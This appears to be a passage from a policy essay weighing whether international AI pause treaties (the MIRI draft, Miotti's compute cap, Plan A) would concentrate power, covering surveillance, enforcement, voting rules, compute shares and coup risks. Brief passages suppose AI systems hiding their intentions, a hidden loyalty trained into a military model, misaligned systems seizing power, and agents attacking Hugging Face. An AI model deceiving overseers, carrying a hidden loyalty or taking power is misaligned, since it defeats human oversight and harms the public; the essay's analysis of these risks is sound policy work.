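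Monitoring would have to spread as training became cheaper. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued that people might eventually be able to train human-level AI with about 10²⁴ operations, which then cost around $1 million. Neither Miotti's proposal nor MIRI's would let anyone use more operations than that. The price of computing has halved about every two to three years since 1945. At that rate, even if an international ban made hardware eleven times as expensive, ordinary progress could cancel the increase within about a decade.

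Barnett thought that also stopping improvements in methods would require worldwide monitoring and a police force able to suppress what people normally regard as free speech. He concluded that a global police state might be the only plausible way to keep a pause going for more than a few decades, though he said this was uncertain.

Officials could use the same powers against their political opponents. An official who reads researchers' messages to look for banned methods can also find out who is organising a protest. Officials could enter an opposition party's offices on the pretext of searching for hidden chips. Critics of the treaty would be especially vulnerable, because anyone arguing that a banned method was safe would have to know something about it.

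Free countries might have trouble staying out of a treaty that required states to monitor their citizens. Bostrom imagines a biological weapon that could kill billions of people in a single use. If one state refused to monitor its citizens because its constitution protected their privacy, other states would have good reason to complain. Governments that thought a small AI project could be equally deadly might press their neighbours to accept monitoring too.

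The effects might also outlast the treaty. Barnett points out that East Germans still vote differently from West Germans, decades after reunification, and suggests that distrust learned during a pause could persist too. But East Germans lived under a dictatorship for about forty years, so their experience shows little about the effects of inspecting data centres.

The argument that a pause would require a police state is strongest for long pauses, and Barnett says he is quite unsure whether a brief one would be good. Bostrom designed his "freedom tag", a wearable surveillance device, for a world in which anyone could build a city-destroying weapon from ordinary materials, whereas frontier training still needs large data centres.

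Barnett may also overestimate how much force a pause would require. He compares countries that would break it to tax havens, which persist because each one profits by undercutting the others. But a tax haven puts itself in no physical danger. Leaders who believed that AI could destroy their own country would have their own reason to keep to the pause, so they would need less policing.

The MIRI draft raises the most serious concerns about concentrated power because it bans research and could last a long time. Miotti's draft would also need to police research as states kept lowering the cap, but it does not explain how. Plan A would need less surveillance because it would not last as long and would make frontier research public.

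### When the examiner is also the developer

Within one country, the body that approves a technology can be separate from the companies that make it. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft but does not build them, and the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs that competing companies make. An AI company could similarly give a regulator its safety case, a detailed argument that its next system will not cause a catastrophe. The regulator would keep the company's secrets from competitors. Carlsmith is reasonably optimistic that countries could make this work under their own laws.

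He is much less hopeful about rival states. If an American company asked an international body to approve a more capable system, its safety case might have to reveal how the company builds and trains that system, which would be among the country's most valuable secrets. Some of the examiners might be Chinese or secretly working for China, so American officials would expect the secrets to leak. A leak would also weaken the treaty, because secret projects could use the new methods to catch up sooner.

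The governments could avoid this by refusing all approvals, which would mean an indefinite halt. They could also share their research, perhaps in a single international project. Or one coalition could restrict everyone else while approving its own systems. With a single project or a dominant coalition, the people who decided whether more powerful AI was safe would also control it. They would have a strong reason to approve anything that increased their power, and no independent examiner could stop them.

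The comparison with aviation regulators answers the objection to domestic regulation but not the objection to a treaty. The IAEA sends inspectors from many countries into nuclear plants, but their main job is to account for nuclear material, which they can do without learning how to build a better reactor. Examiners of an AI safety case might need to know exactly how the company trained its system.

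The best reply to Carlsmith's worry is that sharing research does not require sharing control. Under Plan A, companies would publish their methods and continue to compete, so the examiners would have few secrets to leak. The leading country would have to give up its advantage in methods, which Carlsmith expects its national security officials to resist. He also mentions more neutral examiners and checks by AI systems, but treats both as possibilities that still need to be worked out.

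The MIRI draft avoids most of the risk of concentrating power by banning frontier development. Officials would still have to approve smaller training runs and eventually decide whether to end the halt. Miotti's draft sets a cap that an agency could lift, but doesn't specify who would control that agency.

### Enforcement by the strongest

A treaty needs some way to deal with governments that refuse to join or that break their promises. Because of the veto in the UN Security Council, enforcement against a great power would fall to states strong enough to act without the Council's approval. To coerce a nuclear power safely, they might need overwhelming military superiority, and advanced AI might be the best way to get it. They would then be developing the technology they denied to others. Once they could stop any rival's AI programme, they could make other demands, and nobody could enforce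 the treaty against them.

Some well-known strategies come close to this. Carlsmith describes a 2024 essay in which Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies build AI quickly and limit its adversaries' access to chips. The coalition would then threaten them with its military superiority and offer them a share of the benefits. Amodei was not writing mainly about safety, but Carlsmith notes that such a coalition could also enforce a slowdown. The same year Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, suggested waiting until the United States was clearly going to win and then offering China a deal. By then China could hardly refuse the offer, which would give it a promise of non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for accepting limits on AI.

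Bostrom mentions a world institution that would order every state to dismantle its nuclear weapons but would keep some itself, in case a state tried to rebuild. This might deter cheating, but no state could then remove the institution by force. Barnett warns that creating such an institution might require wars against countries that did not want to join.

Rivals could instead enforce a treaty against each other, so that neither had to dominate. Carlsmith suggests that states could build approved data centres in places their rivals could easily attack if the agreement broke down. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will restrain dangerous projects even without a treaty. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Carlsmith likes that it needs no central authority, but he thinks it looks dangerously unstable, partly because it would fail if one side learned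 to defend its projects against sabotage.

Plan A relies on the United States and China to restrain each other. They could also do so under the MIRI draft, but a smaller state that had never signed would have little protection if they agreed to act against it. Miotti's draft would create no dominant enforcer, because it leaves the Security Council to deal with violations.

### Powers that outlast the danger

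A government might accept a severe treaty after a disaster, when people were frightened and had little time to consider its terms. Bostrom supposes that if terrorists had destroyed several cities with easily made nuclear weapons, the public would probably support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Measures adopted out of fear could be hard to withdraw.

Barnett thinks a temporary AI pause would tend to continue. If governments required proof of safety before lifting it, developers might never be able to provide it, because a capable system could be hiding its intentions. People who feared losing their jobs to AI would have a reason to keep the pause, and so would people who feared a sudden jump in capability when it ended. Officials could sincerely decide every year that it was safer to wait another year. In 2023 he estimated a 10 to 50% chance that governments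 would delay advanced AI by more than ten years without setting an end date.

Barnett's main example is Germany, which suspended nuclear power for three months after the Fukushima accident in 2011. The suspension became part of a broader plan to close all the country's nuclear plants. In the United States, building a nuclear plant remained legal, but he says capacity has hardly grown since 1990, partly because regulators could keep tightening the rules.

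The rest of the record is mixed. Barnett also lists pauses that ended fairly quickly, including the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different organisms, and the 2014 pause on research that could make viruses more dangerous. He counts the 1958 halt to nuclear tests among the pauses that became permanent, but the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, two years before the test ban treaty. Treaties between military rivals have often ended too soon, as the limits on battleships and long-range nuclear weapons did.

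Even a permanent ban on a technology does not necessarily keep anyone in power. Germany closed its nuclear plants and still holds elections and changes governments. None of Barnett's examples shows officials using a ban to stay in office. To do that, they would need powers they could use against opponents, such as control of chips or access to private messages. A treaty's duration therefore matters most if the treaty also grants such powers, because a long treaty gives officials more time to abuse them.

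The objection that a treaty would concentrate power applies most to the MIRI draft and Miotti's cap, since neither has an end date. Plan A has a timetable, but it would eventually transfer military control to AI systems. That might be harder to reverse than any pause, because people would no longer control the weapons they might need to undo it.

### Who makes the objection now

The US government also opposes centralised control of AI, though its stated reasons differ from Caplan's. The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that his government rejected attempts by international bodies to exercise "centralized control and global governance". AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that he repeated the point in New Delhi in February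 2026, saying that AI could not lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralised control". Nonzero's *Trump’s Dangerous AI Nationalism* quotes Trump calling global governance a form of "coercion and dominance".

These officials object to far weaker bodies than the ones Caplan feared. Kratsios spoke as the UN launched discussions in which every country would have a seat. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* notes that the United States was the only country to push back, and that Kratsios's remarks suggested scepticism even of voluntary agreements. An administration that opposes voluntary agreements would probably not accept a treaty just because it had good safeguards against tyranny.

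The investor Peter Thiel's view is closer to Caplan's: he has warned that fear of technological catastrophe could lead people to accept a one-world state. The essay *AI pause will likely backfire* also claims that enforcing a pause would unacceptably raise the risk of "permanent global tyranny", but refers readers to Barnett for the full argument.

Barnett agrees that a global police state would be better than a clearly imminent AI catastrophe, but in 2023 he thought the arguments for catastrophe were too abstract and had too little to do with real systems. He cited GPT-4's generally good behaviour as a reason for optimism. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face weakens that part of his case because it is evidence about real systems, but it does not affect his argument about what a very long pause would require.

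McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, ask who would decide what counts as "safe" or "fair". They fear that limits on AI could also restrict speech and access to knowledge, and that other countries might press the United States to give up some of its constitutional protections. But their main argument is that authoritarian states would cheat and the United States would lose its lead. They want American leadership to continue, and say that countries and companies controlling AI and its supply chains will gain power and influence. People who worry about concentrated power in general would have to ask whether they would be any safer with no treaty and one country keeping that control.

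## Which states and companies would have a say?

If the United States kept its lead, as McBride and Thierer want, most of the control over AI would stay in one country. Two of the treaty drafts, the MIRI agreement and Plan A, would divide it between the United States and China. The drafts differ in what control they leave to everyone else, and two texts that share much of their wording are nearly opposite on this point.

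### Two votes or fifteen

The MIRI agreement, proposed by Scher and colleagues, would put an Executive Council in charge, with the United States and China as its only initial members. The Council would set policy and the budget, and would act only when both countries agreed. Each country could veto decisions of the Coalition Technical Body, the staff who would run the controls from day to day. The Council could invite other governments to join a debate and see sensitive information, but they would have no vote.

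The United States and China would also have a direct say over work in other countries. A training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either side could refuse. The developer would have to show its code and data to the technical body, which would share information about the run with both governments.

Governments without a seat could recommend amendments, but the two members could ignore these recommendations and pass their own amendments. A government that objected could leave with 12 months' notice, but first it would have to give up or disable its larger chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment.

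Short-notice inspections of suspected sites need the consent of the whole Council, so the United States and China could each block inspections on its own territory. They would check on each other through their own intelligence services and routine monitoring of declared sites. No other government could block an inspection that both wanted.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would spread power much more widely. Every party would have one vote in a conference that sets overall policy and elects ten of a council's fifteen members. The other five seats would go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council, who would have no veto. Most council decisions would need only a simple majority, including whether to inspect a suspected site in the United States or China. The agency would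 keep the details of a declared training run confidential unless it found a violation.

Any party could block an amendment to the main text of that treaty. The compute limits would be much easier to change, because that would take only a majority of the council members present. If ten attended, the minimum for a valid vote, six governments could change a limit that applied to the whole world.

| Draft | Who decides | What a decision needs | Role of other states |
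|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI agreement | The United States and China, at first | Both must agree | May recommend changes and join debates if invited |
| Treaty on the book's website | A conference of all parties and a council of 15 | Usually a majority of the council | One vote each in the conference, which elects ten council members |
| Miotti's compute cap | The parties, then a future agency | Agency's rules left to later talks | Not settled for the agency |
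| Plan A | The United States and China | Both raise the ceiling together | Observers who share the benefits |

Miotti's 2023 proposal for a cap leaves the membership of its agency to later negotiations. That year he, Jason Hausenloy and Claire Dennis also proposed a multinational consortium, which Scher and colleagues classify as a plan for a joint global project to develop AI. The members of such a project would decide what to build as well as what to forbid.

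### How would Plan A settle a dispute?

In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander writes that the United States and China would eventually bring other countries into the plan as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". These countries would follow the rules in return for data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth. Alexander considers even this a courtesy, because he thinks no other country can do much with AI on its own.

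*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling disagreements between governments. In the scenario, governments prohibit a training practice when a majority of nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", considers it unsafe. The critique contrasts this with the World Trade Organization, whose members agree in advance on how to settle disputes.

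Governments would want to know the procedure before they let a rival destroy their computing power. The critic points out that nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect a missile launch. But experts would disagree about whether an AI project had become dangerous, so each government would have reason to fear that the other might use the threat for an unrelated purpose.

Kokotajlo replied that his team at the AI Futures Project had debated how much structure to specify and would gladly adopt a better scheme. He thinks governments could decide issues case by case if research were public and each side could punish the other, and that this would still be better than the current situation. He also expects the consortium to include real democracies. The critic doubts that democracies other than the United States would have much influence, because China would not accept a rule that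 let them outvote it.

### Votes and computing power

In *AI race needs a brake pedal*, published in The Korea Times, Nicolas Miailhe, a co-founder of the diplomacy group AI Safety Connect, puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at roughly 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at about 5%. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), a proposal for middle-sized economies, gives the same figures.

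The American and Chinese shares probably come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, which measured a sample of about 500 large systems up to early 2025. These figures are somewhat old and cover only part of the world's chips. Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling points to a smaller Chinese share. If smuggled chips made up about 3% of the world's compute at the end of 2025 and a third of China's compute, China had about 9% of the world total.

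None of the drafts allocates votes in proportion to compute, a rule that would let the United States win every vote alone. Giving the United States and China an equal say would favour China most, since China has perhaps a tenth of the world's compute but could veto every decision. The European Union, with between a third and a little over half as much compute as China, would have no vote under that arrangement. In the fifteen-member council, the United States and China would together hold two votes despite owning most of the world's AI chips.

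### What the others would give up

A superintelligence that nobody could control would endanger people in countries that had no part in building it. A halt would also deny them any benefits that better AI might have brought. If only two governments decided, everyone else would bear both the risk and the loss without having chosen either. Malaysia made a similar complaint about Antarctica, and India about nuclear weapons, but AI would affect far more of ordinary life.

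The MIRI agreement would control even quite small projects. Its approval rule begins at 10²² operations, which would cost about $10,000 based on Matthew Barnett's 2023 figure of around $1 million for 10²⁴. A university in Kenya planning a slightly larger run would need the consent of American and Chinese officials. Scher and colleagues would let the technical body presume approval for safe work such as medical technology, but either the United States or China could veto the exemption.

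Outsiders would also depend on the two powers to keep their promises. One participant in the LessWrong discussion argued that every plan has a close variant that gives more power to those who carry it out, who would always prefer that variant. For example, the United States and China could adopt Plan A without its privacy rules. Kokotajlo answered that a group of governments, some of them democratic, would still be far less bad than a single world dictator, but that is a low standard for a country deciding whether to give up control of its own chips.

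### Why start with two governments?

Scher and colleagues want a small council because an agreement is easier to change when fewer governments have to consent. They also argue that no agreement can work without both leading powers, and that the two together could persuade or pressure nearly everyone else to join. They would let the council admit other states with great power or particular leverage over AI, and leave its final membership to negotiators.

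There is a good argument for letting the two governments in the fastest race begin, since they could stop it without waiting for nearly 200 countries to agree on a text. But a council of two would decide quickly only while its members were on good terms. If the technical body's director lowered the compute cap in an emergency, the change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it. In the fifteen-member council, neither could block the reduction alone. This is an advantage because the cap would need lowering as better methods let developers do more with the same compute.

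Washington would be much less likely to accept the larger council. McBride and Thierer complained in 2025 that even governments that are not building AI want a say. They think other countries would use binding limits on American companies to catch up. A US government that shared this view would be unlikely to join a council in which countries other than the two leaders held 13 of the 15 votes.

Alexander goes too far, though, when he treats other countries' consent as unnecessary. He says the companies and factories that matter are in the United States, China or "client states kept on very short leashes". Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, Dutch machines print the most advanced ones, and South Korean companies make much of the memory. Those governments might not be able to stop a deal between the United States and China, but they could delay its controls. A long halt would need even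 more countries to cooperate, since MIRI expects the next developer to catch up within a couple of years.

### What middle powers and developing countries want

The proposals from middle powers, countries with large economies but far less AI than the United States or China, are mostly about gaining capacity or influence. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* suggests that these countries pool their compute and build frontier models together. It notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That number includes people who have left their home countries, and persuading them to return would be expensive. The paper acknowledges that keeping up with the frontier would probably take much more investment.

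They argue that such a partnership would give its members more weight in global AI governance. It would also add another competitor to the race. Under the MIRI agreement, the partners could not train a frontier model. Giving treaty seats to states that had built one would encourage racing, as would applying the Antarctic rule on research to AI.

Miailhe's version fits a slowdown better. He wants middle powers to pool their research institutions and computing budgets, partly to test AI systems and take part in verification. Australia, Canada, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore already belong to a network of AI safety institutes. Inspectors from such countries could be useful to two powers that distrust each other, and those countries' governments would have something to offer in exchange for a say.

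Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) advises middle powers to secure enough AI capacity and choice of suppliers to bargain, rather than try to match the leaders or cut themselves off from them. It says their best opportunity is in AI for industry and physical machines. This approach would help a country resist pressure from one supplier, but it would help less if a treaty put its suppliers on the same side.

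Developing countries have also pressed for a larger role in AI diplomacy. Critics called their role at Britain's 2023 Bletchley Park summit symbolic, and the French organisers of the 2025 Paris summit invited 90 countries. According to the Atlantic Council, the Paris summit's statement on inclusive and sustainable AI had sixty signatories, including the African Union. A new $400 million fund for public-interest AI also had backers from countries including India, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria.

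The declaration from India's summit in February 2026 had seven themes, including social access, energy efficiency and economic growth, but not a slowdown. CircleID's *AI the Squandered Opportunity in India* criticises the declaration for avoiding the most urgent structural problems and so legitimising the present order. At the same summit India joined Pax Silica, an American-led pact on the security of AI and chip supply chains. A government that wants chips may value a place in that supply chain more than a general promise of inclusion.

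The demands from Paris and New Delhi are mainly about access. Plan A responds by offering to share data centres and wealth, whereas the MIRI agreement would mostly preserve access to AI that already exists. The joint statement that Finland and Norway launched in September 2026 comes closer to asking for a say in how AI is restrained, because its signatories want an institution that could convene states when a model becomes dangerous.

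### Would a freeze protect the leading companies?

No draft gives a company a vote, but a treaty could give some companies an advantage over others. Le Pogam's objection that rules for the largest laboratories would keep out later rivals is partly right about the MIRI agreement, because companies could keep selling the powerful models they already owned while nobody could train an equivalent.

Suppose a leading company owns a model trained with 10²⁶ operations. A newcomer limited to 10²⁴ would need methods a hundred times as efficient to match it. At the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, researchers would find such methods in a little over four years, but the agreement would ban that research. Developers could use only approved techniques in any run above 10²² operations, so a start-up with a better method could not try it at that scale.

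The same limits would restrict the leading companies most. A small company training models with less than 10²² FLOP would need no permission, whereas a frontier company would have to cancel its next model. The leaders could not freely upgrade their old models either, because further training of an existing model would be limited to 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of the limit for a new one. They would still have to compete with one another and with capable models that anyone can download. Protection from newcomers would do little to make up for these restrictions, because the leaders' investors are paying for much more powerful systems.

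Plan A would take away more of the leading companies' advantage, because they would have to publish their methods and the shared ceiling would stop any of them from pulling ahead. One participant in the LessWrong discussion expects them to compete on other things, such as privacy. The AI Futures Project predicts "strong opposition to Plan A from the leading AI companies" because power would otherwise concentrate in their hands. Kokotajlo thinks Anthropic's and OpenAI's present plans would concentrate power at least as badly as the older safety proposals that people criticise for concentrating it.

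Le Pogam's charge is more convincing against a system of licences and standards than against a freeze. If every developer had to pay $5 million for a safety assessment, a company with billions in revenue could easily afford it, but many start-ups would have to give up. Exempting smaller models would avoid much of this problem. The leading AI companies would also be writing their own rules if governments turned the companies' existing safety thresholds into law. Miailhe reports that nine of the twelve leading companies have set their own thresholds for when a model needs extra caution, and that they move them as the race intensifies.

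A treaty could also give chosen companies a protected position in frontier AI development. Under a plan in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), countries would need a certified regulatory system before they could import advanced chips. A public-private partnership led by the United States and its allies could carry out the frontier training runs. Companies in that partnership would gain the right to build the next generation of models, which the MIRI agreement would deny to everyone.

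The calls from Anthropic and OpenAI to pace frontier AI development fall between these cases. Admitting outside evaluators is a small burden for the two companies. The speed limits that Amodei wants in law would restrict Anthropic's own work, so they are hard to explain as an attempt to shut out small rivals. His demand for tighter controls on chips for China is easier to explain as an attempt to shut out rivals, because it would help preserve American companies' existing lead.

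## Would power be less concentrated without a treaty?

If American companies kept their lead without a treaty, their executives and the US government could gain much the same power that critics fear a treaty would create. The objection therefore succeeds only if a treaty would concentrate power more than having no treaty would. Carlsmith worries that restraint would concentrate power, but he accepts that ordinary AI development could do so too. He thinks it is unclear whether some kinds of restraint would make the problem better or worse.

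### How a small lead could grow

At present, a company three months ahead of its rivals has a somewhat better product. Its lead could matter far more once AI systems do most AI research. Suppose automation makes research ten times as fast, and the leader automates its research three months before its nearest rival. By the time the rival has done the same, the leader will have made 30 months of progress at the old speed. In general,

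gap in progress = lead × speed-up

so a lead of seven weeks would become a gap of about 16 months, and a lead of seven months would become a gap of nearly six years.

The tenfold figure is only an illustration, and research may speed up much less because experiments need chips as well as ideas. The rival would still be only three months behind by the calendar, and the leader would have to use those months to secure its position, perhaps by breaking into the rival's computers or persuading a government to shut the rival down. Carlsmith notes that people who discuss alignment often assume that a lead in AI brings permanent military supremacy, and he thinks this assumption could do great harm if wrong. A country with nuclear missiles on submarines might remain hard to coerce for years.

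In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo said it would be much better for the world if AI companies automated other jobs first and their own last, but that they are doing the reverse. If they automate their own jobs first, outsiders might know little about the most capable systems until the companies have already used them to build better ones.

### Rulers who need fewer people

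Anyone who wants to seize or keep power illegally has always needed other people's help. Soldiers can refuse to shoot, and officials can leak plans or resign. The August 1991 coup in Moscow failed partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament. If AI systems did the work of soldiers and officials, and always obeyed whoever controlled them, a plotter would need far fewer people to cooperate.

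A coup of this kind could happen in several ways. A president could replace officials with AI systems that obeyed him personally, even when his orders were illegal. Someone inside an AI company could train a hidden loyalty into a model that the armed forces later bought. Or a small group could keep the best systems for itself and use them to plan, hack and design weapons while everyone else had weaker ones.

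Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that a president cannot use a nuclear arsenal to become dictator of his own country, but that superintelligence would be extremely effective in domestic politics. He thinks this gives many Americans a reason to want a deal with China, even if they are sure that people can control the technology.

A coup could also lead to loss of control over AI. The plotters would have to trust their AI systems with weapons and secrets, and asking other people to supervise the systems would risk exposing the plot. If the systems were misaligned, they might take power for themselves. So measures that make coups harder may also reduce the risk of an AI takeover.

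How much a treaty would help depends on the AI it permits. A halt near today's capabilities would leave governments dependent on human workers and soldiers for longer. Plan A would not, because it allows AI to reach the level of the best human experts. In its scenario, only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37, and most people live on a dividend funded by the wealth AI creates. Strikes would have little effect there, and a government that controlled the dividend could threaten to withhold it. Plan A relies on competition between companies, and on public knowledge of the values they train into their systems, to prevent abuse.

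According to *Introducing Plan A*, AI systems would eventually block coups by refusing to launch nuclear missiles for someone trying to seize power. But in the scenario, AI systems do not control the missiles until about 2040, several years after expert-level AI arrives, and a leader might misuse that AI in the meantime.

Companies and governments are already struggling over who controls AI. In late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, apparently to punish it and intimidate others. At the time, American forces were using its Claude model in operations in Iran. The Council on Foreign Relations cites the dispute as evidence that AI companies and the state have no settled balance of power. The dispute shows that a company can resist a government, and how a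 government might make resistance expensive. Without a treaty, people would rely partly on such companies to limit what governments do with AI.

### How long do leads last?

So far no company has turned a lead into dominance. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many test results into one score for each model. Epoch AI (2026) found that GPT-4 topped the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and that no model since has led for as long. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the top model has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. These figures are for models, so a company that replaced its own best model with a better one could have led for longer.

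Since January 2026, the best models that anyone can download have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, according to Epoch AI (2026). The four-month figure may understate the gap, because 8 points is about seven months of progress at the average rate since late 2024. In *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, the economist Brad DeLong considers a claim that the top model's edge over the others has shrunk from 26% to 6%. He argues that if this is right, AI is no longer a winner-take-all market.

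Progress at the frontier has not accelerated sharply either. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen at a constant rate of 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Amodei sees a speed-up since about the summer of 2026, but it might be too recent to show in a two-year trend.

All of this is good evidence that the race has been close, but much weaker evidence that it will stay close. Leads have been short while people were still doing much of the research, and the fear is about what happens when they no longer are. The index also leaves out internal models that outsiders have not tested, and most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of such a model.

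Power can also come from owning the chips. The Centre for Future Generations warns that power may become concentrated among model developers, chip suppliers and data centre owners. The top-ranked model may change every few weeks, but building a rival to the largest data centres takes much longer. Someone running a downloaded, four-month-old model on a few chips cannot match a company running a million copies of a newer one. The Centre sees open models as a way to prevent concentrated power, provided society strengthens its defences against misuse. Plan A's ban on new open models would weaken this safeguard.

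### Would restraint help authoritarian states catch up?

A treaty could instead spread power to authoritarian states, which some of its critics would like even less. Carlsmith worries that democracies might give up their advantage to these states, which could then use AI to gain great power or even permanent dominance. This could happen if democracies regulated their own companies while authoritarian states did not, or if an international slowdown gave authoritarian states time to catch up and perhaps access to technical secrets.

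It is reasonable to fear that China would overtake the United States if only the United States paused. Every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, but Chinese models have trailed by an average of just seven months, according to Epoch AI. The gap ranged from four to 14 months in data through December 2025. If Chinese laboratories continued at their usual speed during a one-year US pause, they would probably take the lead.

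Chinese AI companies might not keep up their speed if American companies slowed down, because much of that speed comes from following the American companies, as ChinaTalk argued. Kokotajlo agrees, and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it.

A mutual freeze could preserve the American lead. If both countries stopped training new models on the same day, American models would still be about seven months ahead. Carlsmith accepts that a treaty could freeze everyone in place. But the lead would be harder to maintain once foreign examiners had to approve more capable American systems, and China might refuse a deal that kept it permanently behind.

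Plan A would deliberately close the gap with China, because Kokotajlo thinks it would be terrible for a few executives or one president to control all the most capable AI. People who fear a monopoly see Chinese parity as a safeguard, but it is the harm that people who mainly fear the Chinese government want to prevent, so no treaty can fully satisfy both groups.

Parity between the United States and China would be very different from Chinese dominance, because two equally strong countries could deter each other. An authoritarian government could use AI to control its own citizens more tightly whether or not it was ahead. In an open race, China would probably have systems as good as today's American ones within about seven months anyway.

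Equal AI systems would not guarantee equal strength, however. In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander gives the example of American and Chinese economies that start at the same size. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese one by 100%, the American economy would be about nine times as large after ten years. Plan A's limits on economic growth are meant to prevent this, but they would give the treaty's parties a say over much more of ordinary life.

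### Four futures

An open race could end with one coalition winning and imposing limits on everyone else, and a treaty could be run by two governments or by many.

| Future | Who could abuse power | Who could stop them | Could people undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open race | Heads of leading companies, or a government that takes them over | Rivals, courts and voters, while the race stays close | Yes, unless one project pulls far ahead |
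| One dominant coalition | The government that leads it | Its own voters, courts and allies | Only from inside |
| Two-power treaty | Each government at home; both together abroad | Each other, for attacks and cheating; few others | Yes, if either leaves, but the race may resume |
| Broad treaty | A bloc of members, or the officials who run it | Other members, by voting or leaving | Yes, but slowly if members must agree |

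The great advantage of an open race is that nobody needs a rival's permission to build AI, so a mistaken or corrupt authority cannot stop everyone. That advantage lasts only while there are several strong competitors. A government that expected a rival to gain military supremacy might also start a war to prevent it. Carlsmith suggests that even states unconvinced that misaligned AI is dangerous could want a treaty for this reason. Alexander expects the present course to end in "oligarchy or extinction", but leads in the race have been short so far, so someone who doubts that AI research will suddenly speed up can reasonably disagree.

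A coalition of democracies would at least start with elections, courts and a free press. Its supporters can argue that someone will end up with the most power, and that it should be a country whose leaders can lose office. But these safeguards mainly serve the coalition's own citizens, and they could weaken if AI let the leading government carry out its orders with few people. The allies might object, but they would depend on the leader for AI and for protection. Carlsmith is especially worried about enforcing restraint through AI-powered military dominance, even by a democratic coalition. If the leading member of such a coalition became a dictatorship, no outside power could remove the dictator.

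Under a two-power treaty, the United States and China would each have a strong reason to stop the other from cheating. Neither would have much reason to protect the other's citizens, and each might promise not to interfere in how the other treats them. The two governments could also act together against smaller countries. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's plan, one participant said both governments could probably run covert projects with more compute and knowledge than any outsider. The public would therefore rely on two intelligence services to watch each other and report honestly.

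A broad treaty gives more governments a way to object, which makes collusion harder. But a majority of countries could vote to order the United States to close a data centre and be unable to enforce the order, if few of them had significant armies or supplies of chips. On high-stakes decisions, a broad treaty among very unequal members might therefore work like a treaty between two powers. It would protect smaller countries best if some of them controlled things the leading countries needed, such as the machines that make advanced chips.

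Chips would accumulate during a slowdown, so countries that left a treaty could resume the race with more compute than before. Kokotajlo thinks they could have ten or even a hundred times as much, which is why he wants the parties to destroy the data centres built since the deal if it breaks down. That would make a treaty easier to undo safely, but governments about to start racing again would have a strong incentive to keep their own data centres and destroy only their rivals'.

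A slowdown could give countries time to write laws and build institutions that preserve checks and balances as AI spreads. But Carlsmith notes that concentration of power can easily get worse during a pause, whereas technical knowledge rarely goes backwards. For example, a government that respects the courts might be replaced during the pause by one that doesn't.

### Could permanent tyranny be worse than extinction?

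Some people think tyranny could be worse than extinction, because extinction would end all suffering along with everything good, while a tyranny could keep people in misery for as long as the human race lasted. Others reply that people under a tyranny are at least alive, and that most people have found something to value in their lives even under terrible governments.

Carlsmith argues that people concerned about AI safety have been too unwilling to admit a trade-off between preventing permanent authoritarianism and preventing extinction, though he does not claim that authoritarianism is worse. He suggests that some doubt the two outcomes are remotely comparable, and that others doubt anyone could control a superintelligence well enough to rule with it. He is not persuaded that either reason justifies ignoring the danger of authoritarianism.

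A simple calculation shows how much the answer depends on this judgement. Let a good future be worth 1, extinction 0 and permanent tyranny T. Suppose a treaty lowers the chance of extinction by E and raises the chance of tyranny by Q, compared with having no treaty. The treaty is worthwhile when

E > Q × (1 − T)

Suppose an open race has a 20% chance of ending in extinction and a 10% chance of ending in permanent tyranny, and that a treaty changes these to 12% and 13%. The treaty lowers the risk of extinction by 8 percentage points (E) and raises the risk of tyranny by 3 (Q). If tyranny is exactly as bad as extinction, T is 0, and the treaty is clearly worthwhile because 8 is more than 3. If T is −1, tyranny is as far below extinction as a good future is above it. The added risk of tyranny then counts double, but the treaty is still worthwhile because 8 is more than 6. It stops being worthwhile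 when T falls below about −1.7.

The result is different if the race is more likely than the treaty to end in tyranny. If the chances were 15% for the race and 13% for the treaty, the treaty would reduce the risk of both extinction and tyranny, and it would be worthwhile however bad tyranny was. Anyone who thinks tyranny is worse than extinction would then have an even stronger reason to want the treaty. That view therefore cannot show by itself that a treaty is a mistake, but it makes comparing the two chances of tyranny more important.

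How bad a tyranny would be also depends on whether it is permanent. A tyranny with a 1% chance of collapsing each year would last a century on average. That would be dreadful, but people could recover from it, unlike extinction. AI could make such a collapse less likely, because AI officials and soldiers would not lose faith in the regime or die of old age. A treaty that halted AI before it could replace human officials and soldiers would leave a future dictator dependent on people.

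### Beliefs that change the answer

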